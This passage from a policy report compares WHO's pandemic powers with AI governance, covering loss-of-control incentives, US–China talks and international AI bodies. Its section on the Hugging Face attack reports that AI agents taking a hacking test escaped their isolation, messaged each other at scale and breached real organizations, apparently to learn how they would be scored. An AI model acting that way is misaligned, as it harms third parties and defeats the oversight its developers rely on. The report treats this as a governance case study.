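- **Notification.** Governments must assess urgent events within 48 hours, and notify WHO within another 24 if the event may be an international emergency. It qualifies if it meets two of four conditions: a serious impact on health, an unusual or unexpected character, a significant risk of international spread, and a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions.
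- **Unofficial reports.** WHO can follow up news stories and other unofficial information and ask the government to verify them. If the government doesn't cooperate, WHO may inform other states when the risk is large enough.
- **Emergency declaration.** WHO's director-general can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" even if the affected country objects. An expert committee advises on this, and the country nominates at least one of its members.

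WHO can send experts into a country only if that country agrees. An emergency declaration comes with recommendations but doesn't oblige other states to act, and WHO can't sanction states that break the rules.

Ge calls the reform's intervention in state sovereignty revolutionary, but the Independent Panel's *COVID-19* (2021), a review that WHO's members requested, calls the Regulations a conservative instrument that constrains rapid action. Both descriptions are fair, because WHO gained a new power to publish what a government would rather hide, but can use it only after verification and consultation.

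### How WHO stretched its authority during SARS

WHO had acted this way before it had the legal power to. On 27 November 2002, a Canadian-run system that scans news media alerted it to a possible influenza outbreak in southern China. The Chinese government dismissed WHO's request for information. After further reports from Hong Kong, WHO asked again on 10 February 2003, and China confirmed an outbreak but insisted it was under control. Hospital staff in Hong Kong, Singapore and Hanoi then began to fall ill. On 12 March, 15 weeks after the first signal, WHO issued a global alert about the disease that became known as SARS.

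China had no duty to report SARS, because the old Regulations covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. They also gave WHO no clear right to warn travellers away from a country. In April WHO nevertheless advised against non-essential travel to Hong Kong, Beijing and several other places. It also advised against travel to Toronto, but withdrew that advice within a week, after Canada protested. The advice was not binding, but it was close to a sanction because it could deprive a city of much of its tourism.

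Ge recounts that China refused WHO's request for an on-site investigation, which left WHO unsure how fast the disease was spreading. Chinese leaders began to report more openly in April, after a military surgeon told journalists that Beijing was hiding cases. WHO's pressure probably contributed, but it was not the only cause.

The SARS outbreak killed 774 people and ended within months. This was partly luck, since people with SARS were most infectious when visibly ill, so screening and isolation worked well. WHO acted boldly, but it did not have to stop a virus that spreads before symptoms appear.

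### The first weeks of COVID-19

The Independent Panel reconstructed what governments and WHO knew from December 2019 to March 2020.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 December | Wuhan's health authority warns the city's hospitals about an unexplained pneumonia |
| 31 December | WHO learns of it from a Chinese news report, a query from Taiwan and a public bulletin in Wuhan |
| 2 January | A Wuhan laboratory sequences almost the whole genome of the virus |
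| 3 January | WHO formally asks China for verification and receives information on 44 cases |
| 5 January | WHO alerts all governments |
| 11 January | A genome sequence becomes public |
| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China |
| 20 January | Chinese experts confirm that people are infecting each other, and a WHO team arrives in Wuhan |
| 22–23 January | WHO's emergency committee splits over whether to recommend a declaration |
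| 30 January | WHO declares an emergency, with 98 cases in 18 countries outside China |
| 11 March | WHO calls COVID-19 a pandemic, with 118,000 cases in 114 countries |

The system for collecting unofficial reports worked, since WHO knew of the outbreak within a day of the warning to hospitals. But WHO could not make China release the genome sooner, and its staff could not enter Wuhan until China agreed on 15 January. The panel could not compel governments to hand over records, so Chinese officials may have known more than its chronology shows.

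WHO could have done more with the authority it had. It told governments that human-to-human transmission was possible, but the panel thinks it should have advised them to assume, as a precaution, that it was happening. The panel also thinks the outbreak probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January. The director-general had the final say but waited another eight days, until the committee agreed, to declare one.

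WHO should warn of a pandemic before it has proof if a late warning does far more harm than a needless one. If a late warning does 100 units of harm and a needless one does 5, WHO should issue a warning once the chance of a pandemic exceeds about 5%. But about 19 in 20 warnings issued at that threshold would be false, and governments might stop listening. WHO had reason to worry about this. *A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations (2005)* reports that critics accused WHO of spreading unnecessary fear when it declared its first emergency, over influenza in 2009.

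Most governments did little after the declaration on 30 January, and the panel calls February 2020 "a lost month". They then acted mostly on their own. The emergency committee had recommended no travel restrictions, but by 23 March 174 countries, territories and areas had them, according to *Canada's response to international travel during COVID-19 pandemic*. Scholars disagree about whether these restrictions broke the Regulations.

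### Authority, capacity or willingness?

More authority would have helped WHO most in January, when a right of entry might have let its experts confirm transmission between people a week or two earlier.

It would have mattered much less in February, because every government had received the same warning. South Korea, New Zealand, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam used it to contain the virus. According to the panel, governments that waited did not grasp the threat or know how to respond, and "wait and see" looked cheaper while the consequences were uncertain. This was mainly a failure under uncertainty rather than a malign problem. Containment is partly a weakest-link problem, so it also helps other countries, but protecting its own people gave each government enough reason to act.

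Almost every country lacked the capacity to respond. By March the world could make only about 60% of the protective equipment it needed, and by April 75 countries had restricted exports of medical supplies. Countries' preparedness scores did not predict how well they handled the pandemic. The United States ranked highest on one index but fared badly. The panel thinks the scores missed political leadership, trust in government and the ability to adapt, which are much harder to measure than laboratory capacity.

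The current Ebola epidemic is a clearer case of insufficient capacity. The director-general acted quickly, declaring an emergency over an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda on 17 May 2026, before the emergency committee had met, according to TimesLIVE's *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in DRC, Uganda health emergency of international concern* (2026). But detection was slow, and the Congo already had 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths when laboratories had confirmed only ten cases.

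The governments of Uganda and the Congo both cooperated with WHO, but the results differed greatly. Uganda had no new cases between 16 July and late August, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports that the Congo had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths by 17 November. WHO considers insecurity the greatest obstacle to expanding the response there, and no approved vaccine existed for this virus when the epidemic began. Uganda also started with far fewer cases, so the comparison can't show how much its health system contributed to the better result. Still, a right to inspect or punish would have done little for the Congo, because its government was already cooperating.

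### What has changed since COVID-19

The panel wanted WHO to be able to publish information immediately without a government's approval, and to investigate dangerous outbreaks in any country at short notice. States did not grant it a right of entry. In 2024 they amended the Regulations to add a higher alert level, the "pandemic emergency", and a mechanism to coordinate funding for poorer countries. The amendments took effect for most states in September 2025, but the United States rejected them.

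WHO's members also adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, but postponed its most contentious part, an annex on sharing pathogens. The annex would require countries to share samples and genetic data quickly, and would give them access to the resulting vaccines, drugs and tests. Countries can't begin to ratify the agreement until they adopt the annex, according to Hindustan Times' *WHO chief seeks early adoption of pathogen access system*. They missed the original deadline of May 2026, and another round of talks ended on 13 November without a final text. They now aim to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

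The dispute goes back to the distribution of COVID-19 vaccines. By spring 2021 several rich countries had secured enough doses for twice their populations, while fewer than 1% of people in the poorest countries had received one. Poorer countries now want firm guarantees in return for their data, and some want to restrict the database to users who sign contracts with WHO. Richer countries want scientists to have quick and easy access (KBIA, *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo,'* 2026). In September negotiators were still debating which pathogens to cover and which laboratories and databases could take part (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026).

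Under the agreement, participating manufacturers should aim to give WHO 20% of their production in a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article hostile to the agreement, reports this figure and notes that the annex does not yet define who counts as a participating manufacturer.

Uncertainty about who will win or lose does little to help governments reach a deal on pandemics, because each government knows whether its country has a large vaccine industry, even though nobody knows where the next pandemic will start. There is a precedent, though. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because companies could turn them into vaccines it couldn't afford. In 2011 WHO's members agreed on a system in which manufacturers that receive influenza samples promise benefits in return.

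The annex could give countries more reason to report outbreaks by offering them benefits such as vaccines in return. But vaccines arrive months after an outbreak begins, while border restrictions can start the day after a country reports it. A fund that quickly compensated countries for lost trade and tourism would more directly address the incentive to hide an outbreak.

WHO lost its largest donor when the United States withdrew on 22 January 2026. Its members had already cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion and agreed to raise their fixed contributions by 20%. Ge reports that before the withdrawal, fixed contributions made up less than a fifth of the budget, and donors earmarked about 90% of the voluntary money. WHO now has less money but somewhat more freedom to decide how to spend it.

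### Do disasters produce stronger institutions?

The history of WHO gives only limited support to the common expectation that a disaster will persuade states to accept stronger institutions. Some people hope that a warning event will do this for AI.

| Disaster | What followed | New authority for WHO |
|---|---|---|
| Cholera, plague and Ebola, 1991–1995 | A decision in 1995 to revise the Regulations, then years of slow talks | None at the time |
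| SARS, 2003 (774 deaths) | The revised Regulations of 2005 | Substantial |
| Influenza, 2009 | Reviews whose advice states mostly ignored | None |
| Ebola in West Africa, 2014–2016 (about 11,000 deaths) | A WHO emergencies programme and a board to monitor preparedness | Little |
| COVID-19 (at least 20 million deaths) | The 2024 amendments, the unfinished Pandemic Agreement and a fund for preparedness | Little |

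The size of a disaster doesn't determine how much authority states grant afterwards. Of the three disasters with death tolls in the table, SARS killed the fewest people, yet it led to the largest increase in WHO's authority. States had been working on the revision since 1995, and WHO had just shown them how it would use the new powers. The nuclear agreements after Chernobyl also came quickly because voluntary guidelines already existed. A disaster seems to help most when a proposal is ready and states broadly agree on it.

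COVID-19 deepened conflicts between states and helped weaken WHO, the institution responsible for preventing the next pandemic. Poor countries remembered waiting for vaccines, and rich ones became more protective of their supplies and industries. When President Trump ordered the American withdrawal from WHO in January 2025, he cited its handling of the pandemic.

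## How AI risk scores on malignancy and uncertainty

"AI risk" covers several problems, and states' interests conflict much more over some than others. Terrorists might use an AI model to build a weapon, an AI system might escape its developer's control, or rival armies might automate their forces faster than is safe. A government can reasonably cooperate on the first and refuse to cooperate on the last.

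| Hazard | Who pays for restraint | Who gains from it | What success depends on | Malignancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals or terrorists misuse AI | Companies that restrict their models, and their customers | Nearly everyone | The weakest link | Low to moderate |
| States use AI for cyberattacks | The state that gives up an attack | Its intended victims | Restraint by each attacker | High |
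| AI systems escape human control | The leading companies and their governments | Everyone | The weakest link among the leaders, or one good invention | Depends on the size of the risk |
| Rivals automate their armed forces | The state that holds back | Both rivals, if both hold back | Restraint by both | High |

### Misuse for weapons and cyberattacks

Neither the United States nor China gains if terrorists use AI to make a pathogen. SCMP's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* reported in May 2026 that both governments were worried about misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs. Preventing such misuse is mostly a weakest-link problem, because an attacker needs only one capable model without safeguards. Models that anyone can download are the hardest to control, since users can remove the safeguards and developers can't take the models back.

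Commercial competition can make this problem malign. In the smallpox example, the tenth state gained 6.5 by joining the other nine. If it could earn 7 by selling AI models that the others hold back, it would stay out and their effort would fail. In practice, the effort would rarely fail completely. If the best unguarded model is a year behind the most capable one, restricting the latter gives defenders a year to repair software or prepare vaccines.

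Cyberattacks by states are more malign, because a state that hacks a rival benefits from the attack, and giving it up mainly helps the rival. States that are both attackers and victims could promise each other restraint, but hackers hide their identity, so neither side could easily check whether the other was keeping its promise.

One government can sometimes act alone. The Trump administration pressed Anthropic, an American AI company, to disable two of its models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. A company can disable models that run on its own computers, but not copies that users have already downloaded.

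### Loss of control

No state gains if AI systems escape human control. But each may gain by developing AI quickly and accepting some risk that they will.

Suppose two countries can each speed up AI development. Doing so is worth 8 to a country whether or not the other does the same, but each country that does it raises the chance of a disaster in which both would lose 100. If neither speeds up, each gets 0.

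| Risk added by each country that hurries | A country that hurries alone gets | Each gets if both hurry | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | 6 | 4 | Both hurry and gain |
| 5 percentage points | 3 | −2 | Both hurry and lose |
| 10 percentage points | −2 | −12 | Neither hurries |

Between these two countries, the problem is malign only if the added risk is between 4 and 8 points. Above 8, each country holds back out of self-interest. How malign they consider the problem depends on how dangerous they think AI is. Other countries also bear the risk, and they lose even in the first row, where the two leaders gain.

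If the gain of 8 were an equal loss for the rival, hurrying would leave both countries worse off even when the risk is small. The belief that the race has only one winner is therefore dangerous in itself.

A reliable and inexpensive method of controlling AI systems would help a great deal, because one team could invent it and everyone could use it. It would help in the way that substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals helped protect the ozone layer. But companies might still skip the method if it slowed them down, so it would end the conflict between safety and their interests only if using it took very little money and time.

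### Military competition

Military AI is highly malign because each side cares about its strength relative to its rival's. China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Waiting for a human to approve an action takes time, so a state that removes this step can act faster than a rival that keeps it. If both remove it, neither gains a speed advantage and both are more exposed to machine errors.

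US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on 20 November 2026 that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. As he described the agreement, no major military operation should start without a human. VOA reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. China's foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems, according to the Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (volny.centrum.cz). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

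As it stands, a commander could satisfy the promise by approving a whole campaign once and leaving every later attack to machines. In November 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden had made a narrower promise to keep humans in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons. That promise is easier to keep because saving a few minutes is rarely worth the risk of an accidental nuclear war.

### Why one label misleads

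One might give terrorist misuse a 2, loss of control a 3 and military competition a 4 on the four-point malignancy scale that researchers use for environmental regimes. The average, 3, would fit only loss of control and would hide the different remedies these risks need. Help and reassurance suit countries that fear terrorists, while armies that fear each other need verification.

A remedy for one hazard can worsen another. Bessent argues that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to stay ahead. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as saying that "any SI-based attack" comes from Chinese models ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the administration's name for AI). This can't be literally true, since systems made by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organizations in 2026. Even if he is right that a lead helps against hackers, trying to keep it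 gives the laboratories a reason to hurry, which raises the risk of losing control of AI.

### Rivals with some shared interests

Plenty of evidence points to severe rivalry. Trump told reporters after meeting Xi that "whoever wins SI wins". Three days before the meeting, his Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. China threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

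Companies compete too, though some of their leaders want to slow down. On 12 September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published an essay. *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to only the first step on its own. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, agreed with the aim and promised to match that commitment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

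The model of ten states predicts similar behaviour. A company will act alone if doing so barely hurts it, but it has little reason to give up its position while competitors carry on. The leading companies might also favour a slower pace because it would protect their lead, so their calls for one are only moderate evidence of how dangerous they think AI is.

A government could remove this obstacle by slowing every company at once. But Trump said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". VOA reports that he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" in Shenzhen in November. He also told a journalist that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules, but not ones that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

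The main evidence that the United States and China have shared interests is the dialogue between their governments. Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, led the first round in September. Trump and Xi then agreed at their Washington summit to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report.

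Before the November summit, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. At the meeting, Xi called for cooperation against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The governments scheduled the next round of talks for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網.

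Exchanging warnings and testing methods matters, but both governments can do it without slowing their companies or armies. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thinks Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead makes it easier for him to approve talks. The same confidence would make him less willing to accept equal limits, because a state that is sure of winning has little reason to want them. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

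### Facts, values and definitions

Experts disagree about AI partly because they lack facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, leaves open whether AI will help attackers or defenders more in cybersecurity. It concluded in February that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for a full loss of control, but were improving at relevant skills such as working without supervision. Nobody knows at what point those skills would become dangerous. The same kind of uncertainty stopped the students in the threshold experiments from cooperating.

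Forecasts of when AI will match human professionals also differ widely. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports that the median expert surveyed expects artificial general intelligence in 2050, if it arrives before 2100. In July, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first general AI system in 2032. Part of this gap comes from differing definitions, since the institute's experts were judging a very demanding standard, which requires AI to outperform a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

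Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same probabilities. Suppose two governments agree that hurrying adds 5 percentage points to the risk of a disaster, and each counts that disaster as a loss of 100. Hurrying then adds an expected loss of 5 for each. If one values the benefits of hurrying at 8 and the other at 3, the first will hurry and the second will not. More safety research might change the estimate of the added risk, but it can't determine how much either government should value wealth, power or the lives of future people.

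Public statements often mix claims about what is possible with value judgements. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that it was "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over a vastly superior intelligence, a claim that evidence could in principle support or refute. He also wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, which is a value judgement. Somebody might agree with either statement and reject the other.

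Governments also lack shared definitions. 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, argued that the US and Chinese governments first had to agree on what counts as a major risk and as a serious loss of control. It also wanted them to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if one side fails to report one. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese statement, which still calls it AI. The difference in name is harmless, but a disagreement about what counts as an incident could delay a warning.

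### Knowledge that expires

The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that the length of tasks leading AI systems can complete, measured in human working time, doubles about every four months. Suppose an assessment stops being reliable once that length has quadrupled, which takes eight months. If evidence collection ends two months before publication, the assessment is reliable for only six months after it is published, and readers of a yearly report rely on outdated findings for the other half of the year. With a doubling time of two years, the same assessment would be reliable for four years after evidence collection ends.

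Reassuring evidence about AI models tends to become outdated sooner than alarming evidence. Once researchers have shown that a model can help someone build a weapon, later models can probably do so too unless developers prevent it. But a finding that models can't do this may be out of date within months.

Regimes rarely succeed without good knowledge of the problem. The basic chemistry of CFCs stayed the same while scientists studied it, but AI researchers have to keep studying new systems just to know as much as before. Governments can't simply wait for the uncertainty to fall, so they need rules they can change quickly.

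### Do warning events change the picture?

Many people expect governments to cooperate on AI after a frightening accident. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, argues that major change in international institutions requires a crisis, as when the world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. But states agreed on treaties for Antarctica and outer space without waiting for a disaster there, and many disasters have produced no treaty. A comparison of nuclear accidents, the ozone hole and COVID-19 suggests five conditions that make an agreement more likely:

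- A trusted international body already has the experts and procedures to draft one.
- The cause of the event is clear.
- The harm crosses borders.
- The main governments have compatible interests.
- Somebody has a workable remedy ready.

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania alarmed people around the world but did little harm outside the plant. Other governments studied it and improved their safety rules but adopted no treaty. American nuclear companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants.

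The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl spread radioactive fallout across Europe. Swedish workers detected it before the Soviet Union admitted the accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency had members from both Cold War blocs, which helped states agree on the two accident treaties within five months. Nuclear companies also created a worldwide association modelled on the American institute. The Fukushima accident of 2011 had the same official severity rating as Chernobyl, but led only to a non-binding action plan.

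The five conditions are plausible, but they come from a few famous cases whose outcomes were already known. The ozone hole is also a doubtful example, since it may have had little influence on the treaty talks. The conditions are more useful for deciding what to prepare than for predicting what governments will do.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents made by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, were taking a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to learn how the test would score them.

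On 30 July Anthropic disclosed similar incidents, in which its models had breached three real organizations during badly configured tests. OpenAI also acknowledged that its agents had hacked other websites, including an Australian government data portal.

| Condition | After the attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| A trusted international body is ready | No. No international body had authority to investigate |
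| The cause is clear | Yes, within weeks, though outside investigators needed OpenAI's cooperation |
| The harm crosses borders | Only slightly. The main victim was one company |
| Governments have compatible interests | Partly. They want warnings but also want to stay ahead |
| A remedy is ready | Partly. A reporting channel was easy to propose, but reliable control of agents was not available |

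The response was modest, as this evidence would suggest. The United States and China agreed on the incident channel about two months later. In Washington, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. OpenAI paused some training of its newest models for two weeks, a greater sacrifice than either agreement required.

Beijing had confirmed the dialogue in May, so the attack didn't start it, though it may have made the channel seem more urgent. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the September summit brought no major breakthroughs, although analysts valued the working groups it created.

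A channel between Washington and Beijing could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. The researcher Christopher LaRoche asks how, if AI agents broke into sensitive infrastructure, either government would convince the other that it had not ordered the attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and agreed to a partial ban on nuclear tests within months. But they had come close to nuclear war, while the attack on Hugging Face did little harm to either Washington or Beijing.

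A worse incident might increase the pressure to cooperate without changing what each state gains by racing. It could deepen their rivalry if each government blamed the other. It would help most if it convinced both that hurrying was more dangerous than they had thought, which would move them from the second row of the loss-of-control table to the third.

### Can ozone and whaling teach anything about AI?

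Most of the statistical evidence about international regimes comes from slow environmental problems. AI changes quickly, private companies develop it, and people can use it for almost anything. Chesterman contrasts climate change, a slow crisis on which scientists largely agree, with AI, which moves fast and has no such consensus. Governments have struggled with climate change for decades, so they may do even worse with AI.

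Speed is the most serious difference. Thirteen years passed between the first scientific warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol. At the present rate, AI would go through about 39 doublings in that time. Nobody knows whether that rate will last, but a treaty that took that long would probably regulate systems that no longer mattered. The environmental record gives little reason to think that ordinary treaty negotiations can keep up.

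Private development sets AI apart from ozone less than it first seems, because private companies also made CFCs. Chesterman notes that states still have power over markets, infrastructure and the companies themselves. But AI companies know much more than governments about their newest systems, and they decide what to build and when to release it. Access to information therefore matters more for AI than it did for ozone, because scientists could measure CFCs in the air without anyone's permission.

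A general ban on AI would be much harder to justify than the ban on CFCs because AI has so many uses. The techniques used to build a dangerous AI system may also produce medicines and ordinary software. States can still forbid particular uses, such as letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons, or set conditions for the most capable systems.

The odds from the environmental databases should therefore be given almost no weight for AI. The reasoning about incentives applies better, because it concerns what states stand to gain, whatever activity is being governed. Weapons and pandemics are also closer comparisons, since they involve secrecy, rival powers and decisions under time pressure.

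So far in 2026, governments have agreed to steps that require little sacrifice and avoided those that require more, which fits the explanation. Realists would have expected the same, so this is weak support. If Washington and Beijing accepted a limit on military AI that required substantial sacrifice while they still saw each other as rivals and couldn't check each other's compliance, that would be strong evidence against both the explanation and realism.

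## What the international AI bodies can and cannot do

No global body can force a company to hand over an AI model, delay its release or stop training it. The existing bodies hold meetings, publish reports and test models that developers agree to share. The European Union's AI Office can demand information and impose fines, but it covers only companies that offer their models in Europe.

| Body and starting year | Members | Budget and staff | Access to AI models | How it decides | Powers | Results by late 2026 |
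|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of national AI institutes (2024) | Nine countries and the EU (December 2025) | No shared budget announced | Through its members, with developers' permission | Voluntary cooperation | None | Joint tests and shared methods |
| UN scientific panel (2026) | 40 experts | No budget announced | None of its own | The experts agree on their own reports | Can assess evidence | Preliminary report (July 2026) |
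| UN Global Dialogue (2026) | All UN members | Supported by UN staff | None | Consensus | None | One meeting (July 2026) and a summary |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | 21 signatories, one of which has ratified (October 2026) | No body of its own yet | None | Through a conference that can't meet yet | Could monitor and recommend | Not in force |
| AI summits (2023) | Whoever the host invites | Paid for by the host | None | Each state chooses whether to sign | None | Statements, company promises and new national institutes |
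| G7 Hiroshima process (2023) | Seven rich democracies and the EU | Uses OECD staff | None | Consensus | None | Code of conduct (2023) and company reports (2025) |
| EU AI Office (2024) | Part of the European Commission, serving 27 states | More than 125 staff (2025) | A legal right since August 2026, but little practice | The Commission decides | Can demand information, evaluate, restrict and fine | Binding requests to companies (from August 2026) |

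### Institutes that test with permission

The network of national institutes began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom took over as coordinator. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, although most AI systems come from China or the United States.

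The network's first joint test was of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. The institutes tested its general knowledge, its abilities in several languages and how often it made things up. Jackson (2024), in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*, reports that even minor differences in method could change the results. This matters because a treaty that limits what models may do needs a test that gives the same result whichever institute runs it. But Meta had released the model months earlier, so the exercise couldn't have delayed its release.

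Individual institutes have had more influence than the network. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the American institute test their models before and after release. Jackson (2024) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements were not legally binding. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that American government testers had found two new security flaws in its ChatGPT agent, and that it fixed them within one business day. The testing changed the company's behaviour as well as producing findings, but this is OpenAI's own account, and it might have found the flaws later without help.

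This kind of access is fragile, even for Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute is the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful AI models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. But it has no authority of its own over American companies. In September 2026 the Trump administration told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American authorities considered them secure. Anthropic then stopped British officials from reviewing its Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The administration reversed the decision in October after British lobbying. Asked whether the new arrangement would last, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said one had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

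### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly appointed the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and came from more than 2,600 candidates, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). They first met in March and published a preliminary report on 1 July, much faster than the climate panel, which took two years to produce its first report.

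The report covers seven areas, from AI science to child safety. Its main warning is Collingridge's dilemma again: governments need evidence to act, but "by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late" (press release quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). The panel also counted more than 40 governance frameworks and ethical guidelines for AI, and found that hardly anyone tests whether they work (WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up*, 2026). A fuller report should follow in 2027 (Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*).

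The panel does well on legitimacy, since its members come from every region and nearly every government that voted supported them. Its credibility is more open to dispute. McNeil (2026) objects in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* that a "strictly scientific, non-political mandate" can't cover questions such as how countries should attract private investment in AI, because the answers depend on political values. His objection is reasonable, but it doesn't affect the panel's ability to report whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

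The mandate's breadth seems the bigger problem. António Guterres called the mandate "intentionally broad" in *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. The panel has forty people to cover seven areas, an average of fewer than six for each. The panel also has no right to see unreleased models, so on the most dangerous systems it depends on what companies and national institutes choose to publish.

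Governments received the report five days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which left them little time to change their positions. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended the Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). Their governments agreed on little. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI rules based on human rights, while the developing countries and China did not mention human rights in their joint statement. Governments also said little in their statements about where states could deal with AI as a threat to peace.

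The most common theme was access to AI technology. In the consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This is a sensible priority for a country without a leading AI company, because such a country can do little about loss of control but has much to gain from the technology. Access to AI could become the basis of a bargain, like help with peaceful nuclear energy in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

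Nobody has proposed such a bargain in the Dialogue so far. The next session is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have to seek "common understandings on priority areas" for a UN review that September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The first session's chairs reported that governments still disagreed about the scope, priorities and institutional form of AI governance. There is no sign yet that the Dialogue has changed what any government does about AI, but it has met only once, which is too little to judge it by.

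### A convention, four summits and a code of conduct

The Council of Europe, an organization of 46 European states that is separate from the EU, calls its 2024 convention the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The convention requires parties to assess how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to give people a way to complain.

By late October 2026, the Council of Europe's AI convention had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Canada, but only the EU had ratified it (Dutch government treaty database, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members (eucrim, *Spotlight Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The EU is not a member, so the convention needs four more ratifications,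 including at least three from members.

The EU, which is the convention's only party, declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through its AI Act, which was already law. For these companies, it has therefore promised roughly what it was doing anyway. The convention doesn't apply to national defence or to most research and development, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. So it would do little about military competition or about a model that escapes from a laboratory during development.

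The lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). Governments that sign gain a reputation for supporting binding rules when those rules hardly bind them yet. Signing still has some legal effect, because a signatory must not defeat a treaty's purpose before ratifying it. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* argues that the convention's value will depend on whether states outside Europe ratify it.

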